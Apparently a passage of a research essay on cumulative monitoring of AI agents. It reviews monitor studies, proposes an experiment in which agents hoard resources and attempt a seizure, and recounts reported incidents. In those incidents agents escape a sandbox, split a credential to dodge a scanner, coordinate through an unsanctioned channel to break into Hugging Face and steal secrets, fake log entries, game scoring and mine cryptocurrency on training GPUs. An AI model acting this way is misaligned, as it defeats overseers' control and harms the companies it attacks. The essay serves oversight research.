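Companies that offer AI models usually screen each conversation separately, so people who want to misuse a model can avoid detection by dividing the work among several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested a monitor that pools evidence across accounts. It scores each conversation for suspicion and groups similar ones. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reviews it all together and decides whether to refuse the request.

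Brown and colleagues hid 50 simulated attacks in ordinary traffic and repeated the test with five different samples of that traffic. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. Their false-alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused at least one request.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Pooled evidence | Each conversation alone |
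|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81–87% caught, 2.4–3.1% false alarms | 75% caught, 2.7% false alarms |
| 100 | 65.8% caught, 1.47% false alarms | 55% caught, 1.47% false alarms |

Pooling helps at both levels of traffic. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, but these figures do not clearly show this. The advantage is 6 to 12 percentage points in the first row and 11 in the second. The pooled monitor catches a smaller share of attacks in the second row because there is more traffic and a stricter limit on false alarms. With looser settings in the heavier traffic, it caught 85% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 4.3%, while reading conversations separately required a rate of 9.0% to catch as many.

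Even at a rate of 1.47%, a stream of 27,200 harmless conversations, the number Brown and colleagues give as an example, would produce about 400 false alarms. During two months of adversarial testing, the team also found that ambiguous examples stayed in the monitor's memory too long and caused many false alarms. The final version removes duplicates and judges each case on its most suspicious material.

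In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) found that more memory does not always help a monitor catch attacks spread over many sessions. The study compared three methods that used the same language model as the judge. One read each session alone, one read the complete log in a single pass, and one kept only the 50 fragments ranked most informative. On a second, harder set of test cases, in which single sessions revealed less, the first two methods lost about half of their ability to catch attacks. The method with 50 fragments held up and did best on both sets.

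The complete log fitted easily within the model's input limit, so the model missed evidence it had been given. But the experiment is small. Azarafrooz, of Intrinsec AI, used 54 scenarios per set, models from one developer and first-draft instructions, and presents the results as a first look at the problem. The results support choosing evidence carefully more strongly than they support the specific number 50.

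Neither monitor is a test of the proposal about resource totals, because both look for people misusing AI and pool suspicion rather than an agent's own gains. Both also favour the strongest evidence, which would help little in the opening case, where every two-dollar gain looks the same and none looks suspicious. A monitor that remembered only 50 of these gains would count $100 of the $2,000 that the agent takes in a year. A plain sum includes every small amount, so the total that can escape detection grows only with the square root of time.

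Keeping a running total of money also avoids the failure that Azarafrooz found with complete logs. Ordinary software can add a thousand payments without missing any, so no language model has to find the pattern. Credentials are harder to total because some are dangerous only in combination. A monitor that selects related fragments and reads them side by side could supplement a running total of credentials.

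### An experiment that would test the proposal

Replaying past incidents, as OpenAI has done, can test whether a monitor detects them. It cannot show how an agent would respond to being monitored, because the agent's actions are already fixed. To study that response, researchers would need to run live agents in a simulated company. Each run could last 1,000 jobs, about a year in the opening case. Every job would come with simulated money, computing time and credentials. The agent could return what was left or keep it, and could carry notes between jobs.

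An experiment could let an agent gather resources and, at any point, make one irreversible attempt to seize a company's accounts. Its chance of success would depend on what it had gathered, and the run would end after the attempt. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) uses part of this design. Its agents lose power every turn and can take up to 5 units from a shared battery or 10 units from a forbidden grid. Because they keep losing power, the experiment tests how they act under pressure. A test of patience would remove that pressure and let agents take any amount from the forbidden source.

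Researchers would vary the following conditions.

| What changes | Versions | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | Jobs only; a goal that a hoard would serve; carelessness with leftovers | Whether the monitor distinguishes a schemer from an untidy agent |
| The leftovers | They last; they expire after each job | Whether the agent keeps things because they will be useful |
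| The chance of success | It grows with the hoard; it never changes | Whether the agent waits only when waiting helps |
| The risk of replacement | 0.1% per job; 1% per job | Whether a greater hazard makes the agent act sooner |
| The monitor | None; each job alone; running total; both | Whether totals reveal what single jobs hide |
| The announcement | The agent knows about the monitor; it does not | Whether monitoring deters or hastens an attempt |
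| The response to an alarm | Shutdown; removal of the surplus | Whether a milder response leaves the agent less reason to strike |

Agents given only their jobs would show whether current models accumulate resources unprompted. Agents assigned a goal beyond their jobs would test the monitor, as the 40 instructed runs in *SysAdmin* did, since a monitor that misses them would probably also miss an agent that schemes without being told to. If agents keep many more leftover resources when those resources last than when they expire, they are probably keeping them for later use. If they keep the same number in both cases, they are probably just failing to clean up.

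To compare monitors fairly, researchers would have to give them all the same false-alarm rate over a whole run. They would set the alarm limits on one group of honest runs and check them on another. If the true rate is 5%, they would need about 450 honest runs to measure it to within two percentage points. The jobs would also have to vary in resource use as much as real work does.

Because monitoring can lead an agent to attempt a seizure sooner, the main measure should be the number of successful seizures per 100 runs rather than the number of alarms. Researchers should also record the largest surplus each agent holds before an alarm, the date of every attempt, and how much honest work the agents complete. *Human Values Matter* (2026) counts gathering resources as power-seeking only when it goes beyond what short-term survival requires. Researchers could adapt this definition by counting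 as surplus any resources beyond what the agent's current job requires.

Testing every combination would take hundreds of conditions, so experiments should first compare monitors, using agents with an assigned goal. In the hypothetical example for the waiting rule, monitoring cut the success rate from 58% to 25%. An experiment would need about 40 runs per monitor to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large, and about 390 runs per monitor to distinguish 30% from 20%.

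The hardest problem is making the simulation believable. A capable model may recognise it as a test and behave well, or it may treat the assigned goal as a role and attempt a seizure it would never attempt in real work. Researchers could ask agents after each run whether they suspected a test, though the answers might be unreliable. They could also compare an agent given its goal in instructions with one that acquires it through training, like the agents the TrojAI team trained to imitate a treacherous turn.

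## What deployed AI agents have done

In July 2026, OpenAI described its staff's first use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, the model was told to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the rules of the public contest it was working on called for posting them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and published the results on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the posting, but rival entrants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

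In another task, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. A security scanner detected a credential and blocked the attempt, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them as its program ran. Each step could look acceptable on its own. Like the agent in the opening case, the model divided something up to avoid an alarm, but it did so within a single task and to finish that task.

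OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads everything the model has done so far in a session. If those actions together suggest that the model is evading a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It did not publish the number of cases, the detection rate or the false-alarm rate. The replays were imperfect because the model did not always repeat its original behaviour. OpenAI had also learned from these failures when it designed the safeguards, so the test provides little evidence of how well they would catch new kinds of misbehaviour.

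The misses matter more for slow accumulation than OpenAI's judgement suggests. In one, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and began logging in to its user's other machines without a good reason. It also tried and failed to log in to colleagues' machines. One such login may well be minor, but a monitor that reads each session separately would not detect that they were accumulating, even after a hundred.

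### The attack on Hugging Face

On 20 July 2026, the day it published that account, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

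The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, intending to isolate them from one another. But they all fetched software from the same package server, and some found they could leave messages there. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through this unsanctioned channel. About 700 of them joined the attack.

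According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents took at most four hours to find a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. Once they could run commands on one Hugging Face server, they gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They also copied four private source code repositories. Hugging Face could cancel the stolen keys, but nobody can be sure of getting copied data back.

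The access that made this possible had grown over a longer period, as OpenAI's timeline shows.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents gained | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Internet access and six Hugging Face users' keys that were already public | An internal OpenAI team saw some of the activity |
| 26 June | Administrator rights on the package server and two new administrator accounts | An alert came the next day, but the test continued |
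| 9 July | An account at a storage company, and control of a sandbox that somebody had rented from the cloud company Modal | Hugging Face alerted Modal on 13 July |
| 10–13 July | 14 Hugging Face users' keys, then access to its servers, source code and private network | Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July |
| 19 July | 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own store | OpenAI began stopping the test five and a half hours after an alert |

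On 19 July, the agents read the secrets more than two hours after the alert sounded. A daily or weekly review of totals would have been useless at that stage, but it could have helped in late June, when the agents had administrator rights but had not yet reached Hugging Face's servers.

### What OpenAI was watching

OpenAI's report does not describe a running total of the credentials, accounts or computing power its agents held collectively. The events that drew attention were noisy. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. On 4 July, the agents sent the package server so many requests that it stopped working. On 19 July, a tool detected unusual requests from accounts linked to the server.

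Responders on 27 June traced the scanning to the ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the package server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the failure on 4 July, responders found an unauthorised account and signs that agents had administrator-level control. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and started a fresh server, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incidents still did not understand why the message board mattered. Much as at THORP, some staff had seen evidence that did not reach the people who could have acted on it.

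OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

A simple inventory of administrator accounts would have revealed part of the problem without any statistics. The agents had no legitimate need for these accounts, so they should have had none. They created two on 26 June, nine days before responders found evidence of one. By the final clean-up on 20 July, responders had 22 to remove.

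The incident is weaker evidence that overseers needed to monitor totals specifically, because many of the agents' individual actions were blatant. OpenAI later ran its "auto-review" system, which checks risky actions before an agent takes them, on a sample of the agents' records. In these preliminary tests, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. Per-action monitoring might therefore have stopped much of the attack if OpenAI had been using it at the time.

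### Resources that outlast the agent

The agents pooled what they found, so a separate total for each one would have shown little. The agent that started the main message board had limited computing time. When a newcomer appeared with the same task and much more computing time, the first agent sent it a file of findings and let it take over the research. The newcomer later coordinated hundreds of others. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, but their posts remained available to the rest. Those that stopped included all eleven that the investigators' AI analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack.

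The pool also outlasted the model that had done most to create it. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found signing keys that earlier agents had left on the package server and used them to regain administrator access. To see what a new agent could inherit, overseers would have had to track the total for the server, or for all the agents together as in the designs for joint limits.

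Wiping the server on 6 July removed the old messages, but within three days of the rebuild, agents running the model behind most of the attack had found a new way to leave messages. That model had trained during weeks when the message board and a route to the internet were available. When OpenAI reviewed past training, it found that the model had probed its surroundings more and more often over part of one run, sometimes earning reward for it. So the slowest accumulation in the case was in the model's learned habits, which an inventory of keys would not show.

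### Task or longer aim

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the scoring system worked. Early accounts, based on far less of the agents' reasoning, said they were looking for answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for material that would help them pass the test, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent had been exploring its abilities somewhat cautiously, not trying to break things.

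Many of the agents had tasks that they could not complete honestly. In OpenAI's tests, no model had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret code that proves success. However, they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also inspect their records and reject a code they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version made no such check, so an agent could have submitted the code and passed.

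The inspection that the agents imagined led them to look for ways to fake their records and then to attack Hugging Face for clues about the scorer, rather than deterring them. This fits the earlier model of deterrence, in which added risk gives an agent no reason to abandon a scheme if it has nothing to gain from honest work. An agent gains nothing from honest work on an impossible task. The comparison is only suggestive, since nobody repeated the test with agents that expected no inspection.

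The records contain some brief examples of waiting. On 13 July, agents with a working attack on the package server held it back for a coordinating signal and used it more than five hours later. Another agent had promised to disable the software it was supposed to break into, so that others could learn from the result. It then tried to postpone the experiment by two hours, noting that the step was irreversible and would waste its remaining budget. A third dropped a plan to tamper with the scoring after estimating that it would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a 20% risk of failing the task.

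These agents weighed risks and irreversible steps much as the investment models assume, but they waited hours rather than months, and the benefits they sought would have ended with the test. They also cared about more than their own scores. Some agents, often those with little budget left, risked their own tasks to gather information that only others could use. An agent that cared only about its own reward within the episode would have had little reason to do this, although many of these agents already believed they would fail.

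Agents can also corrupt the records that monitors rely on. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts they analysed, where an agent appeared to run one command but another ran instead. All the examples they found were small tests. OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs its own monitors read, so the two accounts may refer to different runs or different logs. In either case, it is safer for a company to take a running total from the bank or the server than from the agent's account of its actions.

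The investigation has important limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. They looked almost entirely at 7–13 July and did not study whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern. There was too much text for them to read themselves, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, mostly running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught several mistakes by these agents and could not rule out that the agents had deliberately deceived them.

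### Mining at Alibaba

ROME is a rare example of an agent that reportedly took resources with no obvious use in its task. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME as an agent for multi-step software work. Researchers with links to the Chinese company Alibaba trained it partly by reinforcement learning. They observed "unauthorized repurposing of provisioned GPU capacity for cryptocurrency mining", according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. GPUs are the processors used to train AI models, and mining uses processors to earn digital money. The instructions for ROME's tasks did not mention mining.

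Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) is unclear about whether the agent mined cryptocurrency or only tried to. It first says that the agent started mining, then that the researchers found it attempting to. The researchers' own words support the first description, since they say that the agent diverted computing power from training and raised costs. In the quoted passage, they do not say how much power it diverted, whether it earned any money or who would have received it.

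The alarm came from network security, not from tracking computing time. According to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected a burst of policy violations. The researchers checked the alert times against their training records and found that the alerts coincided with periods when the agent was running code. Cointelegraph quotes the researchers as saying that the violations recurred intermittently across multiple runs with no clear pattern in time.

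A budget for computing time might have missed the mining, because the researchers had already paid for the GPUs and total GPU hours could have stayed the same while less of that time went into training. To find such a loss, overseers would need a balance like THORP's, comparing the hours used with the training work completed. Stopping the program would free the processors immediately but would not recover the lost time or any money already sent elsewhere.

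ROME's motive is less clear than that of OpenAI's agents. The researchers called the behaviour an instrumental side effect of the agent's use of tools. Mining looks more like the accumulation that the proposal predicts, because money could serve an agent with plans beyond its current task. But hijacked computers are often used for mining, so the language model may have reproduced a pattern from its training text. The mining recurred across several runs, but this doesn't show that the agent had a lasting plan, because each run could have started the mining afresh.

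### What developers and official bodies now track

Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI monitored models' reasoning mainly in the agents its staff used for programming, and gave less attention to research tests like ExploitGym. OpenAI says it now intends to monitor every setting in which a model can use tools. Its monitors check the model's written reasoning, actions and sequences of activity for signs of deception, data theft or evasion of safeguards. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Such a rule would have changed the decision on 27 June to continue the test after a genuine warning.

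OpenAI says its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate after it knew what to look for, and its report gives no false-alarm rate. The improved network controls will also measure traffic volume, and new alarm rules will cover unauthorised coordination between agents and between runs.

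These measures are closer to cumulative monitoring than judging each action separately, but they mostly target suspicious events. The published plan does not mention a standing list of everything OpenAI's agents can access, or a running total of money, computing time and credentials across runs. An agent like the one in the opening case could therefore still go unnoticed.

Official bodies have begun to describe the danger of agents pooling resources. In their August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues include groups of agents that take over shared infrastructure, or that together acquire abilities no single agent has and nobody approved. A government would still need developers' and customers' records to count what such a group held.

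The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a public database of AI incidents. Its entry *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026) shows how rough these records can be. An AI system wrote the summary from press coverage, and the explanation of why the case qualifies begins with a lawsuit over a chatbot and a person's death, apparently because the same article covered both. The database can help people find reported events, but it includes an agent's slow accumulation of resources only after somebody has noticed it and a journalist has written about it.

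### Cases that nobody noticed

Incident records over-represent agents whose actions are easy to notice. OpenAI's agents overloaded a server and attacked a company that published its own account, while ROME set off a firewall alert. An agent that set aside two dollars from each job would do none of these things. Even the Hugging Face case began with less noticeable activity. Agents were writing files to the package server by 20 April and leaving requests for one another by 12 May, but OpenAI pieced together the full sequence only after the attack.

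The absence of known cases is weak evidence that none occurred if each case is unlikely to become public. Suppose ten agents had slowly accumulated resources, and each independently had a 5% chance of becoming publicly known. There would be a 60% chance that none appeared in any record. After finding no records, someone who initially thought ten cases and no cases equally likely should lower the probability of ten only from 50% to 37%. If each case had a 50% chance of becoming known, the same lack of records would lower that probability to about 0.1%.

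Developers could make the lack of reported cases more informative by searching old records for anything agents left behind, whether or not an alarm had sounded. After the attack, OpenAI used new methods to review millions of past runs and found that agents had sometimes set up improvised channels during training as well. To search for slow accumulation in a similar way, developers would start with every account, key and rented machine that still exists and try to identify which agent obtained it and for which job.
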